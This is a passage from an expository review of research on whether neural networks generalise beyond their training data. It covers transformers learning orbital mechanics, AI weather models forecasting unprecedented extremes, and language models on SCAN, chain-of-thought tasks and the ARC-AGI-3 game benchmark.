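In Newtonian mechanics, the state consists of the bodies' masses, relative positions and relative velocities. These are continuous quantities, so the researchers replaced the 0 and 1 labels with random linear functions of the state. They fine-tuned the transformer on 100 such functions and compared it with a model that received the true state. The transformer often made similar predictions for very different states, and different predictions for similar ones.

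They then fine-tuned it to predict the force of gravity on each planet. In our own solar system, the predicted forces were poor even after the transformer had seen the correct force at 1 per cent of the points. In a larger experiment with about 10,000 solar systems, they used *symbolic regression*, a search for a short formula that matches a set of numbers, to find the law behind its predictions. Newton's law is F ∝ m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. The search gave a different formula for each of five samples:

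| Sample | Formula for the force |
|---|---|
| 1 | [sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45] / (1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(e^m₂)) |

The same search recovered Newton's law all five times from a simple model that had the true state, so the method can work. But symbolic regression always returns some formula, even for numbers that follow no simple law. The five formulas are therefore good evidence that the transformer's predictions did not follow Newton's law, but weak evidence that the transformer had learned five other laws.

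Vafa and colleagues also gave three language models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) a planet's path and the force at 10 of its 450 points, and asked for the force at the rest. Most results were poor, although the models' training data surely covered Newton's law of gravitation. The researchers did not tell the models that the numbers were forces, so the models would have had to infer this.

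### From Kepler to Newton

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, argue that the transformer failed because its design lacked three simple inductive biases.

The first problem was how the transformer received positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals, each about 2 million kilometres wide, and treated every interval as a separate word. Each word started with a random list of numbers, so the transformer had to learn from data which intervals were close together. Liu and colleagues found that, after training, a linear formula could recover the coordinates from these lists with an R² of only about 0.86, which turned a circular orbit into four fuzzy clouds.

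In a simpler test with waves, they measured how the quality of the learned map depends on the number of intervals V and the number of training points D:

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V¹·³³ / D¹·¹⁵

Doubling the number of intervals therefore takes about 2.2 times as much data to produce an equally good map. With large data sets, extra data helped even less than this formula predicts. Cutting the number of intervals from 7,000 to 128 greatly improved the map, but such wide intervals make predictions less precise.

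Liu and colleagues therefore gave the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers. This had worked less well for Vafa and colleagues, probably because small errors accumulate over a rollout. In Liu and colleagues' simulations, the predicted planet often fell into the sun or flew off to infinity. They fixed this by adding random noise to the past positions during training, so that the network learned to cope with slightly wrong inputs. For orbits with a semi-major axis (half the longest diameter) between 0.5 and 2, a noise level of 0.1 gave the most accurate predictions. With the best settings for each method, continuous coordinates beat intervals at every size of data set.

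The remaining choice was how many past positions the network could use. The table shows the R² with which a linear probe recovered two kinds of quantity from the network's activations.

| Positions visible | Shape of the ellipse | Force of gravity |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.998 | about 0.9 |
| 2 | about 0.9 | 0.999 |

With 100 positions, the network seems to fit an ellipse to the past path and continue it, as Kepler did. With two, it seems to calculate the force, as Newton did. For a short time step Δt, the laws of motion give approximately

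next position = 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt²

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line. To predict the curve, a network given only two positions has to compute the acceleration, which is the force divided by the planet's mass. A network given 100 positions can instead use the shape of the whole path.

### Did the researchers need to know the answer?

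Liu and colleagues say their biases are general and do not require knowledge of the law of gravity. This is convincing for the first two, because anyone who studies moving objects could assume that nearby positions are related and that measurements contain errors. These assumptions are much weaker than the built-in equations described in an earlier section. They are also much weaker than those behind the graph network that Vafa and colleagues cite, which recovered the law of gravity after its designers had built in Newton's laws of motion.

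The limit of two positions is harder to defend. Liu and colleagues chose it because they knew that Newton's equation needs only the current and previous positions. A researcher who didn't know this would probably choose the limit in the usual way, by trying several and keeping the one that gave the most accurate predictions. That method would have selected Kepler's model, because the network that saw more positions was less affected by noise and predicted better, just as it selected colour over shape on Coloured MNIST.

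The right limit also depends on what varies in the data. Liu and colleagues gave every star the same mass, whereas in the original experiment the mass ranged from half to five times the sun's. When the mass varies, two positions are not enough to predict the next one, because a planet at a given distance accelerates more towards a heavier star. A network would need at least three positions to estimate the star's mass from the planet's motion.

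A researcher who doesn't know the law in advance could also choose the limit by testing networks on orbits unlike those in training. Liu and colleagues speculate that a network that has learned the governing mechanism will do better in radically new situations. They acknowledge that their linear probes work only if someone already knows which quantities to look for.

### Decoding a state, using it and extending it

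Decoding a state from a network's activations shows that the information is there, but not that the network uses it. For example, probes found the current intersection more than 90 per cent of the time in models trained on taxi routes, yet those models could not handle detours. A failed probe shows even less, because the information may be encoded in a form the probe wasn't trained to find. Othello-GPT's board was hard to decode until researchers looked for "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white.

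The evidence is stronger when changing the decoded state makes the predictions change to match, because this shows that the network uses the state. The Othello experiments show this for predicting legal moves, but they do not show that the network would use the board state to learn another task.

Success on new tasks is the most direct evidence that a network's knowledge of the state helps it generalise. Failure is harder to interpret, because fine-tuning changes the network and may damage what it had learned. In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) argue that this happened in the orbit experiment. They repeated it and used a linear probe on the network without changing its weights. They report that the probe recovered physical quantities on unfamiliar systems with correlations above 0.90, compared with about 0.05 where fine-tuning had destroyed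 the learned structure. The fine-tuned network had discarded quantities that change along an orbit, such as speed and distance, and relied on constants such as mass. Three of the five false laws of gravity fit this pattern, since they contain a mass but no distance.

Fine-tuning does not always cause such damage. In a simulation of turbulent gas, Internò and colleagues recovered the internal energy about equally well from the frozen network (correlation 0.83) and after full fine-tuning (0.81). When fine-tuning does cause damage, a physicist could still read the law from the original network, but an engineer who fine-tunes it would get the wrong forces.

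## Can AI weather models forecast extremes absent from their training data?

Weather forecasting is a good test of whether learned patterns can replace known laws, because physics-based and AI models forecast the same events and the outcome is soon known. A physics-based model divides the atmosphere into a grid and calculates its next state from equations for motion, heat and moisture. An AI weather model learns from past weather to predict the next state, usually six hours ahead, and makes longer forecasts by using each prediction as input for the next (a rollout). Most learn from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model. ERA5 is public, so researchers can check whether a storm has any precedent in the training data.

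The equations apply to storms of any strength. In a tropical cyclone, for example, the circling air approximately satisfies

g ∂Z/∂r = V²/r + fV

where g is gravity, Z the height of a surface of equal pressure, r the distance from the centre, V the wind speed and f a term for the Earth's rotation. Near the centre the last term is small, so doubling the wind takes about four times the slope, even in a storm stronger than any on record. A learned model has to infer such relationships from the storms in its data.

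AI models now match or beat the leading physics-based models at forecasting everyday weather and run thousands of times faster. It is less clear how well they forecast *gray swans*, events that are physically possible but absent from the historical record.

### Training without strong cyclones

In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (2025), Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues retrained FourCastNet, an early AI weather model from NVIDIA, on edited versions of the ERA5 data for 1979 to 2015. They measured a cyclone's strength by its lowest air pressure, which falls as the storm intensifies. One version left out every moment when the pressure anywhere in the tropics was below 988 hectopascals (hPa), which removed roughly all Category 3 to 5 storms and a quarter of the data. A control version left out the same amount of data at random but kept the strong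 storms. They trained five copies of the model on each version and tested them on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023, whose pressure in ERA5 fell below 970 hPa.

The versions trained on the full data or the control data forecast these storms fairly well, but made them somewhat too weak. In forecasts from the version trained without strong storms, storms intensified at first, but the intensification slowed sharply near 988 hPa and the pressure barely fell below 980 hPa. If a storm was already stronger than that when the forecast began, this version predicted it would weaken. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, almost all the forecasts from the full and control versions reached Category 5 strength, while every forecast from the version trained without strong storms stayed above 980 hPa for five days. Those weaker forecasts would have led people in the storm's path to expect a moderate Category 3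 storm.

Ordinary tests did not reveal the problem. The version trained without strong storms did about as well as the others at forecasting global weather, weaker cyclones and the paths of the Category 5 storms.

The model's training data contained pressures below 988 hPa only in storms outside the tropics, and the model did not generalise from these to low pressures in tropical cyclones. Storms outside the tropics draw their energy from contrasts between warm and cold air, while tropical cyclones draw theirs from condensing water vapour, so wind and pressure are related differently in the two.

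Removing strong storms from a single ocean harmed forecasts less than removing them globally. Models trained without strong storms in either the Western Pacific or the North Atlantic still forecast that every test storm there would intensify, and many forecast pressures fell well below 970 hPa. These models were mostly less accurate than models trained on all the data, perhaps because they had fewer strong storms to learn from. The Western Pacific alone accounted for about half of the storms removed in the global version. The transfer between oceans surprised Sun and colleagues, because location can be inferred from the inputs and the model could have learned separate rules for each ocean.

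The test required a large jump, from Category 2 to Category 5, so it does not show how the model would handle a storm slightly stronger than any in its training data. It also covered only one older model. The researchers expect similar results from other models because they learn in the same way, but testing this would require retraining newer models, which is expensive.

Even after FourCastNet was trained on all the data, its forecasts broke the balance equation above within about 200 kilometres of a storm's centre. The model can evidently forecast strong storms without having learned that equation, so adding it to the loss, as physics-informed networks do, might not help with unprecedented storms.

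### Dubai's rainfall in 2024

*Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways to forecast an event that has no local precedent. A model can learn from weaker events in the same place (*extrapolation*) or from similar events elsewhere that were at least as strong (*translocation*).

The table gives the highest 12-hour rainfall for the storm that flooded Dubai in April 2024, averaged over a square 100 kilometres wide around the city. GraphCast comes from Google DeepMind, AIFS from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) and FuXi from researchers in China.

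| | Rainfall (mm) |
|---|---|
| Highest in the training data | 33 |
| The 2024 storm in ERA5 | 60 |
| GraphCast, 5 days ahead | over 50 |
| GraphCast, 8 days ahead | over 40 |
| AIFS, 5 days ahead | over 50 |
| FuXi, 5 days ahead | about 25 |
| FuXi, 1 day ahead | 44 |

The case shows that a learned model can forecast a storm far outside the local record. ECMWF's physics-based model also forecast the storm quite accurately, so the case is not evidence of an advantage for AI.

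The conditions were less unusual than the rainfall. The southerly wind and the humidity were both high for Dubai, but each had been that high there before, though not at the same time. The training data also included many storms of the same type elsewhere in the Northern Hemisphere with as much rain or more.

To test whether GraphCast had relied on similar storms in other regions, Sun and colleagues fine-tuned it on altered data in which no such storm outside the Dubai area brought more than 30 mm of rain in 12 hours. Its rainfall forecast for Dubai fell to slightly above 30 mm. It still predicted the winds and pressure correctly, and its global accuracy hardly changed. The researchers conclude that the original forecast depended on translocation, which means applying what the model learned from storms in other regions to Dubai.

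The experiment is good evidence that GraphCast applies what it learns about rain elsewhere to Dubai, but weaker evidence that it cannot extrapolate. The altered data kept the heavy storms but gave them false totals, which taught the model that conditions for 90 mm of rain produce only 30 mm. Even a model that could extrapolate would have learned this false limit. The FourCastNet experiment is a cleaner test of extrapolation because it removed the strong storms from the training data.

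GraphCast also underestimated heavy rain that did have precedents. Five storms of this type between 2020 and 2023 brought 90 to 100 mm in 12 hours, but its five-day forecasts peaked at 30 to 60 mm, although its training data included a storm with 126 mm. One likely cause is training on squared error, which favours forecasts near the average of the possible outcomes and so smooths out the peaks. If a storm will drop 60 mm on one of two towns, each equally likely, and none on the other, the forecast with the lowest average squared error is 30 mm for both, even though neither town will get that amount.

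This smoothing grows with the length of the forecast, which probably explains why FuXi predicted 44 mm for Dubai one day ahead but only 25 mm five days ahead. A model may therefore underpredict an extreme even if it can extrapolate.

### Records for heat, cold and wind

A single storm may be a lucky case, so Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, used every record set in 2020. They counted a value as a record if it was more extreme than any in ERA5 from 1979 to 2017 for the same grid cell and calendar month. This gave 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. They used these to compare HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based model, with GraphCast, FuXi and Huawei's Pangu-Weather.

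Across all weather in 2020, the AI models generally had lower errors than HRES, except for Pangu-Weather on temperature. For record heat, cold and wind, HRES had lower errors than every AI model at almost all forecast lengths. Its lead was largest for short forecasts and shrank beyond five days. The pattern was the same in 2018 and with the versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather adapted for operational use.

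In two-day forecasts, the AI models' errors grew almost linearly with the margin by which a record was broken. If a model never forecast temperatures above the old heat record, its error on a new record would be at least as large as that margin. Zhang and colleagues say the AI models behave as if they had a soft cap of this kind. They forecast heat records too cool and cold records too warm, and predicted too few records overall. HRES was much less biased, and its error on cold records stayed nearly constant regardless of the margin.

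Testing only on days that turned out extreme makes any imperfect forecast look too mild, but the same kind of selection applied to HRES. The researchers also repeated the comparison on events that the models had forecast as records, and HRES still did better. However, the number of records overstates the independent evidence, because one heatwave can break records in many neighbouring grid cells.

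These results also suggest that translocation has limits. The records are local and monthly, so a temperature that breaks the June record in Siberia may be ordinary further south. The AI models had probably trained on many comparable values from other places, yet their forecasts were still too mild.

### Better tracks, weaker winds

GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi each give a single forecast. Newer models produce an ensemble, a set of possible forecasts, so they have less need to average the possibilities into one smooth forecast. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) tested three ensemble models, GenCast and FGN from Google DeepMind and FourCastNet 3 from NVIDIA, on 178 tropical cyclones of Categories 1 to 5. They compared the models with IFS-ENS, ECMWF's physics-based ensemble.

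They turned the storm positions in each ensemble into a probability map and checked the probability it gave to the storm's actual position. The table shows how often each AI model beat IFS-ENS on this measure. It leaves out storms that appeared in too few of the forecasts.

| Storms | AI model | Better than IFS-ENS |
|---|---|---|
| 106 storms, 2021–2023 | GenCast | 68% |
| 106 storms, 2021–2023 | FourCastNet 3 | 58% |
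| 41 storms, 2025 | FGN | about 90% |
| 41 storms, 2025 | GenCast, operational version | 78% |

FGN and GenCast also located the strongest winds more accurately in 2025. But both underestimated peak winds at short and medium range, while the average error of IFS-ENS stayed within 10 per cent. In both AI models, winds rose as pressure fell in nearly the same way as in ECMWF's analyses, with rank correlations of −0.83 and −0.84, compared with −0.88. Chalumeau and colleagues caution that this does not prove the models have learned a physical mechanism.

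These gains don't contradict the earlier failures, because the researchers did not select storms that went beyond the training data. Predicting a storm's path may also require less extrapolation than predicting its strength. The large-scale winds that steer a cyclone are not rare, which is probably why FourCastNet predicted the paths of Category 5 storms well even when trained without strong storms. However, *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) reports that Pangu-Weather predicted tracks better than physics-based models overall but did worse on rare sudden turns, such as Typhoon Khanun's in 2023.

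The models may underestimate peak winds partly because of their training data, rather than because they fail to generalise. ERA5 underestimates the strongest winds in cyclones, and FGN and GenCast still forecast storms of about the same strength as ERA5's after being fine-tuned on ECMWF's more detailed analyses. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* describes WeatherNext Cyclones, a model that also learned from a database of historical cyclones. Its forecasts of the track, strength and size of storms from 2023 to 2025 were on average as accurate as those that leading operational models made at least a day closer to the event. This shows that learned models can predict intensity well, but not that they can do so for storms stronger than any in their training data.

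An experiment with StormGen, a model that generates rainfall scenarios for southeast Texas, comes closer to testing that. In *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records*, Tsao, Chaney and colleagues (2026) removed from the training data 96 recorded sequences with the most extreme combinations of duration and peak rainfall, including Hurricane Harvey. They then gave the model the early rainfall of each and an instruction to generate an extreme storm. For a typical removed storm, about a third of the generated versions came within a factor of 1.25 of both its duration and its peak. But the instruction told the model that the storm would be extreme, which a forecaster would not know in advance. Storms were also removed for their combination of duration and peak, so the model may have been able to generate some of them by recombining familiar durations and peaks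 rather than extrapolating.

### Combining equations with learned parts

Hybrid models keep some of the physical equations and learn the rest. NeuralGCM, from Google researchers, solves equations for large-scale motion and uses a neural network to account for processes that the equations leave out or that are too small for its grid. It might extrapolate better than a purely learned model, but in 2025 Sun and colleagues noted that this still needed thorough testing.

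*Gray Swan Factory* (Hakim and Agrawal, 2026) leaves open whether NeuralGCM's hybrid design can extrapolate. The model closely followed the path of Hurricane Fiona in 2022, but gave it a central pressure of 976 to 990 hPa over two days when the real storm was at about 930 to 935 hPa. This error is weak evidence about the hybrid design, because the study used the coarsest version of the model, with grid cells roughly 300 kilometres wide, which cannot represent a hurricane's core. Hakim and Agrawal also searched for small changes to the starting conditions that would send a strong storm to the US east coast, and one produced a storm of 919 hPa, deeper than Hurricane Sandy's 940 hPa in 2012. This shows that NeuralGCM can simulate a very deep storm, but no observation can confirm that the atmosphere would have behaved that way.

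Weather services mostly use another kind of hybrid, in which a physics-based model follows an AI forecast. McTaggart-Cowan, Magnusson and colleagues (2026), in *WP-MIP*, an international comparison of forecasting models, describe the method, called spectral nudging. In simplified form, the model calculates

rate of change = physics + (AI forecast − current state) / τ

where τ sets how strongly the AI forecast pulls on the model. The pull acts only on large-scale patterns, where AI forecasts are most accurate. The equations produce the local detail, including extremes that an AI model might smooth away.

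A similar division of labour worked well for the floods in North China in July 2023. According to *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (2026), a regional physics-based model gave useful forecasts of 400 mm of rain 8.5 days ahead when Pangu-Weather supplied the conditions at the edges of its region. When a physics-based global model supplied them, the lead time was only 3 days. Pangu-Weather does not forecast rain, so the regional model's physics produced the rainfall forecast. This result comes from a single event.

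AI can also help estimate how often extremes occur. Lancelin, Wikner and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Boosted Rare Event Sampling to Characterize Extreme Weather*, trained a fast AI model on 100 simulated years from PlaSim, a simplified physics-based climate model. They then ran 400 PlaSim simulations of a summer, using the AI model at regular intervals to forecast which were likely to produce a heatwave in France or the US Midwest. The researchers duplicated those simulations, dropped less likely ones and corrected the final probabilities to account for this selection.

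The method accurately estimated the strength of heatwaves that occur once in 50,000 years. The 400 ordinary simulations gave reliable estimates only for heatwaves that occur at least once every 50 years or so. The AI model alone was wrong even about heatwaves that return every few decades, but it ranked the simulations well enough to guide the physics-based model, PlaSim. The estimates describe PlaSim's climate, and Lancelin and colleagues did not test how closely its extremes match those of the real atmosphere.

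## How far do large language models go beyond their training data?

Weather researchers can search a public record to check whether a model's training data included a similar storm. Outsiders can rarely check the training data of large language models, because the companies that build them keep most of it secret. Researchers therefore train their own models on data they control, or invent problems unlikely to resemble anything a model has seen.

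### New combinations of familiar words

In 2018, Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni introduced SCAN, which became a standard test of compositional generalisation. It pairs about 20,000 simple commands with the actions they stand for. For example, "walk left twice" stands for "turn left, walk, turn left, walk". Lake and Baroni trained recurrent networks, the usual design for language tasks before transformers, to translate commands into actions.

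When the commands were split at random into training and test sets, the best network got more than 99 per cent of the test commands right. In a harder split, the training data contained "jump" only as a command on its own, while other verbs also appeared in phrases such as "walk twice" and "run twice". The networks then got only about 1 per cent of the new "jump" commands right. The training data did not strictly rule out that "jump" behaves differently from other verbs, so this split tested inductive bias. People expect a new verb to combine with other words as familiar verbs do, but the networks had no such bias.

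A network can learn this bias from suitable training. In 2023, Lake and Baroni trained a transformer on many small invented languages. For each language, the network saw a few phrases with their meanings and had to interpret new phrases. Word meanings changed between languages, so memorising them didn't help, and the network had to learn how to combine words it had only just seen. On a new language of this kind, it did about as well as people. It still failed on SCAN commands that needed longer sequences of actions than those in training.

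Large language models later did much better on SCAN, but only with the right prompt. In *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), Zhou and colleagues gave an OpenAI model 14 examples of how to break a long command into shorter ones and translate those in turn. The model got at least 99 per cent of commands right, compared with 16 per cent when the examples showed ordinary step-by-step reasoning. SCAN had been public for four years by then, so the model may have seen it in training. In a more controlled study, *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization* (2025), Redhardt, Akram and Schug found that ordinary networks learned to handle new combinations as models and data grew, provided the training data covered enough of the possible tasks.

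### Step-by-step reasoning on controlled data

Many language models write out intermediate steps before they answer, which is called *chain-of-thought* reasoning. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) tested whether this helps with new tasks. They trained models from scratch, so they knew exactly which tasks were new to the models.

The tasks used short strings of letters and two operations. "Advance" moves every letter 13 places forward in the alphabet, going back to A after Z, and "rotate" moves the first letter to the end. Advancing ABCD gives NOPQ, and rotating it gives BCDA. The models had to apply two operations in a row and write down the intermediate string as well as the answer.

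The models made no errors on pairs of operations from the training data. In one test, that data contained every pair except two advances. Each advance moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet, so two advances turn ABCD into NOPQ and then back into ABCD. The models always got the intermediate string right, but only 0.01 per cent of their final answers were correct. In training, a rotation, which moves the first letter to the end, had always followed a first advance. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the models imitated the most similar task in their training data, which here would give OPQN.

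In another test, models trained only on "advance, then rotate" had to rotate first and then advance. They got every intermediate string wrong but every final answer right, because the two operations give the same result in either order. Correct answers were therefore no evidence that the models had followed the instructions.

Changes in length and format also caused failures. Models trained on strings of four letters failed on strings of three or five, and tended to add or drop letters to reach the familiar length of four. Models also failed on problems with a different number of steps from those in their training data. Stray symbols in the question lowered accuracy, especially when they appeared among the letters or the names of the operations.

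These results understate the models' ability, because a single wrong letter made an answer count as wrong. On a standard measure of overlap with the correct text, where 1 is perfect, the models scored 0.69 on new combinations and 0.29 on entirely new operations. The main experiments also used only two operations. Seeing three pairs gives a model little evidence that operations combine freely, whereas Lake and Baroni's 2023 network had been trained on many languages.

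The models also quickly learned a new combination of two operations after further training in which about 0.015 per cent of the data showed it. Zhao and colleagues take this as evidence that models depend on similar patterns in their training data. But it could also mean that the models already knew both operations and lacked only the assumption that the two can be combined.

Results from small models may also not carry over to frontier systems. The models trained from scratch had between 62,000 and 3 billion parameters and were trained only on strings of letters, whereas a frontier model's training data includes many examples of people combining instructions. Zhao and colleagues partly address this objection by fine-tuning two existing language models, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, which showed similar trends. However, fine-tuning on a narrow task can damage what a model has already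 learned, as Internò and colleagues argued about the orbit experiment. Zhao and colleagues also acknowledge that they can't measure how far a question lies from a commercial model's secret training data.

### Learning a game by playing it

The ARC-AGI tests, which the computer scientist François Chollet began in 2019, use newly invented problems instead. In the first version, the test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change, and must apply the same change to a new grid. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that language models that answer without step-by-step reasoning still did poorly on these puzzles in March 2026. Reasoning models now score above 90 per cent. Step-by-step reasoning evidently helps, which suggests that it does more than replay familiar patterns, unless training had made the puzzles familiar.

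ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of 135 small games, 110 of them private. The player sees a grid of 64 × 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or select a cell. The player gets no instructions, so must find out what the actions do and what counts as winning. The games use only basic ideas such as objects, symmetry and gravity, with no words, numbers or cultural symbols.

The score depends on how many actions a player needs:

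score for a level = (human actions / AI actions)²

The human figure is the number of actions taken by a fairly efficient player among those who finished the level. If that person needs 10 actions and the AI system needs 100, the system scores 1 per cent. Reasoning between actions does not lower the score, and later levels count for more. A system can therefore get a low score even if it solved levels, because it solved them inefficiently.

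The foundation's statement that humans can solve every game is based on a test in which ten members of the public tried each one. The foundation kept the games that at least two of them completed. OpenAI estimates that the average tester would have scored 48 per cent on the public games.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was the best model when ARC-AGI-3 was released. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* gives its score as 0.25 per cent, behind a Google model's 0.37, but the foundation raised Claude's score to 0.50 in April.

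The foundation then analysed 160 runs by two slightly later models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which also scored below 1 per cent. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that the models noticed the effects of single actions but could not combine them into an understanding of how the game worked. In one game, Opus 4.7 had learned by the sixth step that one action turned a container and another poured paint, but it never worked out that it had to line up the container before pouring.

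The models also mistook new games for ones they knew from their training data, such as Tetris or Pong. GPT-5.5 took one game for Breakout, in which a ball knocks out bricks, although the game was about combinations of keys.

Scores rose quickly after that. The table gives percentages on the semi-private games, which the foundation uses to test commercial models. A *harness* is the software that connects a model to the game and determines what the model remembers between moves.

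| Date | Model | Standard harness | Harness with the provider's own memory features |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5 | – |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8 | – |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2 | – |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7 | 99.9 |
| December 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8 | 97.5 |
| December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3 | 100 |
| December 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2 | – |

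The December figures come from a news report, Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, and the September ones from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

GPT-6 Astra kept notes in a compact code of its own. One note recorded the turn, where the player was, which way it faced and that it was carrying nothing. Others listed the rules of a game and the planned order of moves. ARC Prize calls these notes symbolic world models. Zhao and colleagues' results suggest caution, since what a model writes need not match how it reaches its answer. But with the provider's memory features, Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96 per cent of levels, which would be very unlikely if it had misunderstood the rules.

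### What the harness changes

Astra's two scores come from the same model, so the difference between them can't come from its training data. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains the difference for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time from past moves and brief notes. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. Each picture of the grid has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell, only about 42 pictures fit within that limit.

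OpenAI's own settings keep the private reasoning and summarise old material instead of deleting it. On the public games, they raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent. ARC Prize later tested Astra both ways, with different amounts of reasoning before each move:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | OpenAI's memory features |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
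| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 |

Astra did better with OpenAI's settings and no extra reasoning than on the Standard harness with maximum reasoning. Much of its trouble on the Standard harness therefore seems to have come from losing track of what it had worked out, not from being unable to work it out. This may also explain why low reasoning effort did worse than none, because a model without private reasoning may put more of its thoughts in its visible reply, which the harness keeps.

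Memory settings do not explain all the progress. GPT-5.6 Sol reached only 38.3 per cent with the same kind of settings, on games that the foundation says are easier. On the Standard harness, scores also rose from 7.8 per cent for Sol to 62.7 per cent for Astra. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports instead compared Sol's 7.8 per cent with Astra's 99.9 per cent, which came from different harnesses.

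A harness can also contain human knowledge about the games. One built at Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a version of one game but left it at 0 on another, because the strategy its designers had supplied did not transfer. Chollet therefore rejects harnesses made for the benchmark but accepts general settings available to every customer, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. By that standard, Astra's 99.9 per cent is legitimate. It is arguably also the fairer comparison with people, who remember their reasoning from one move to the next. ARC Prize still reports the Standard score because its conditions are the same for every provider, and because it thinks a generally intelligent system should succeed under them too.

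### Were the games new to the models?

The private games keep a model from memorising solutions, but a company can still train on similar games. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper describes how this could work for the older grid puzzles. A model invents puzzles, solves them, checks the solutions automatically and trains on the successful reasoning. After millions of rounds, an unseen puzzle is likely to resemble one the model has practised.

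The foundation believes that something like this happened with the first two versions of the test, by accident or on purpose. In one run, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think correctly matched the number 3 to green and 6 to magenta, as ARC puzzles do, although the prompt had not mentioned this colour code or the name of the test.

The ARC Prize Foundation deliberately made ARC-AGI-3's private games different from the public ones. It also considered two games probably too similar if one program could solve both and was at least 50 per cent shorter than two separate solutions combined. This test makes the games differ from each other, but it can't measure how much they differ from a company's private training data.

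The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* raises the question of how far Claude Opus 5 generalises beyond its training data. Anthropic developed the model after the format of ARC Prize's private puzzle games became public. ARC Prize credits the model's score on those games to better logical reasoning. But on Witness, another private set of puzzle games, Opus 5 improved on its predecessor, Opus 4.8, by far less than it did on ARC Prize's games. When a Witness puzzle used common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making a move. It did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined its rules in a more unusual way. Guanghan Ning, who made Witness, says these results are consistent with training on similar games, but that his test can't identify what data Anthropic used.

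Preparing for the type of game used in ARC-AGI-3 clearly helps. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs won a separate ARC-AGI-3 competition with an offline system that scored 72.56 per cent. The competition games were hidden, so the team could not have copied their solutions, but it knew what kind of game to expect. The high scores of commercial models are therefore good evidence that they can learn new rules within a known type of game, but weaker evidence that they can handle unfamiliar types of problem.

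### Do language models need a separate world model?

Yann LeCun, who proposed the JEPA design for world models, argues that language models will not reach human-level intelligence. Dina (2026) reports in *A toddler beats ChatGPT* that LeCun says they handle sequences of symbols well, but that a child learns more about the world by watching it than the biggest chatbot learns from all the text online. In his 2022 proposal, LeCun suggested that people can handle new situations because they have learned internal models of how the world works.

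Results on ARC-AGI-3 challenge the strongest version of this view. GPT-6 Astra worked out the rules of unfamiliar games from how they responded to its actions, then used those rules to plan. ARC Prize had wrongly expected AI systems to keep needing more actions than people even after they could solve the games. When the best score was still 7.8 per cent, Alberto noted in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that the test would be within reach of AI by the end of the year if the trend continued. People who think more training will be enough can point out that scores rose quickly without engineers building a separate world model.

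But "more training" can mean several things. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper distinguishes larger models trained on more text, which made little progress even on the first ARC puzzles, from systems that reason before they answer, which did much better. It also argues that such reasoning works best in fields where the model has enough knowledge and a computer can check the answers. Success in games is unusually easy for a computer to check, so rapid progress on them may not carry over to tasks without a clear test of success.

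The games also avoid much of what LeCun considers difficult. Each picture reaches the model as text, the rules contain no chance, and nothing moves while the model is thinking. A robot catching a falling cup has to act in time, using blurred and incomplete images. ARC Prize says that the test does not represent the complexity of the real world and that Astra's score does not make it an artificial general intelligence. ARC Prize defines that as a system that can learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human.

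The disagreement is partly about what "world model" means. According to 蒋 (2026), in *追逐通用人工智能，世界模型多头并进*, a Chinese digest of an English article, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell complains that the term has come to stand for whatever current AI lacks. She says it is unclear what such a model should represent, or whether representing physical reality would produce the general intelligence people hope for. Astra had a world model of each game it understood if a list of rules in a model's notes counts as one, but the games did not test for a simulator learned from watching the physical world.

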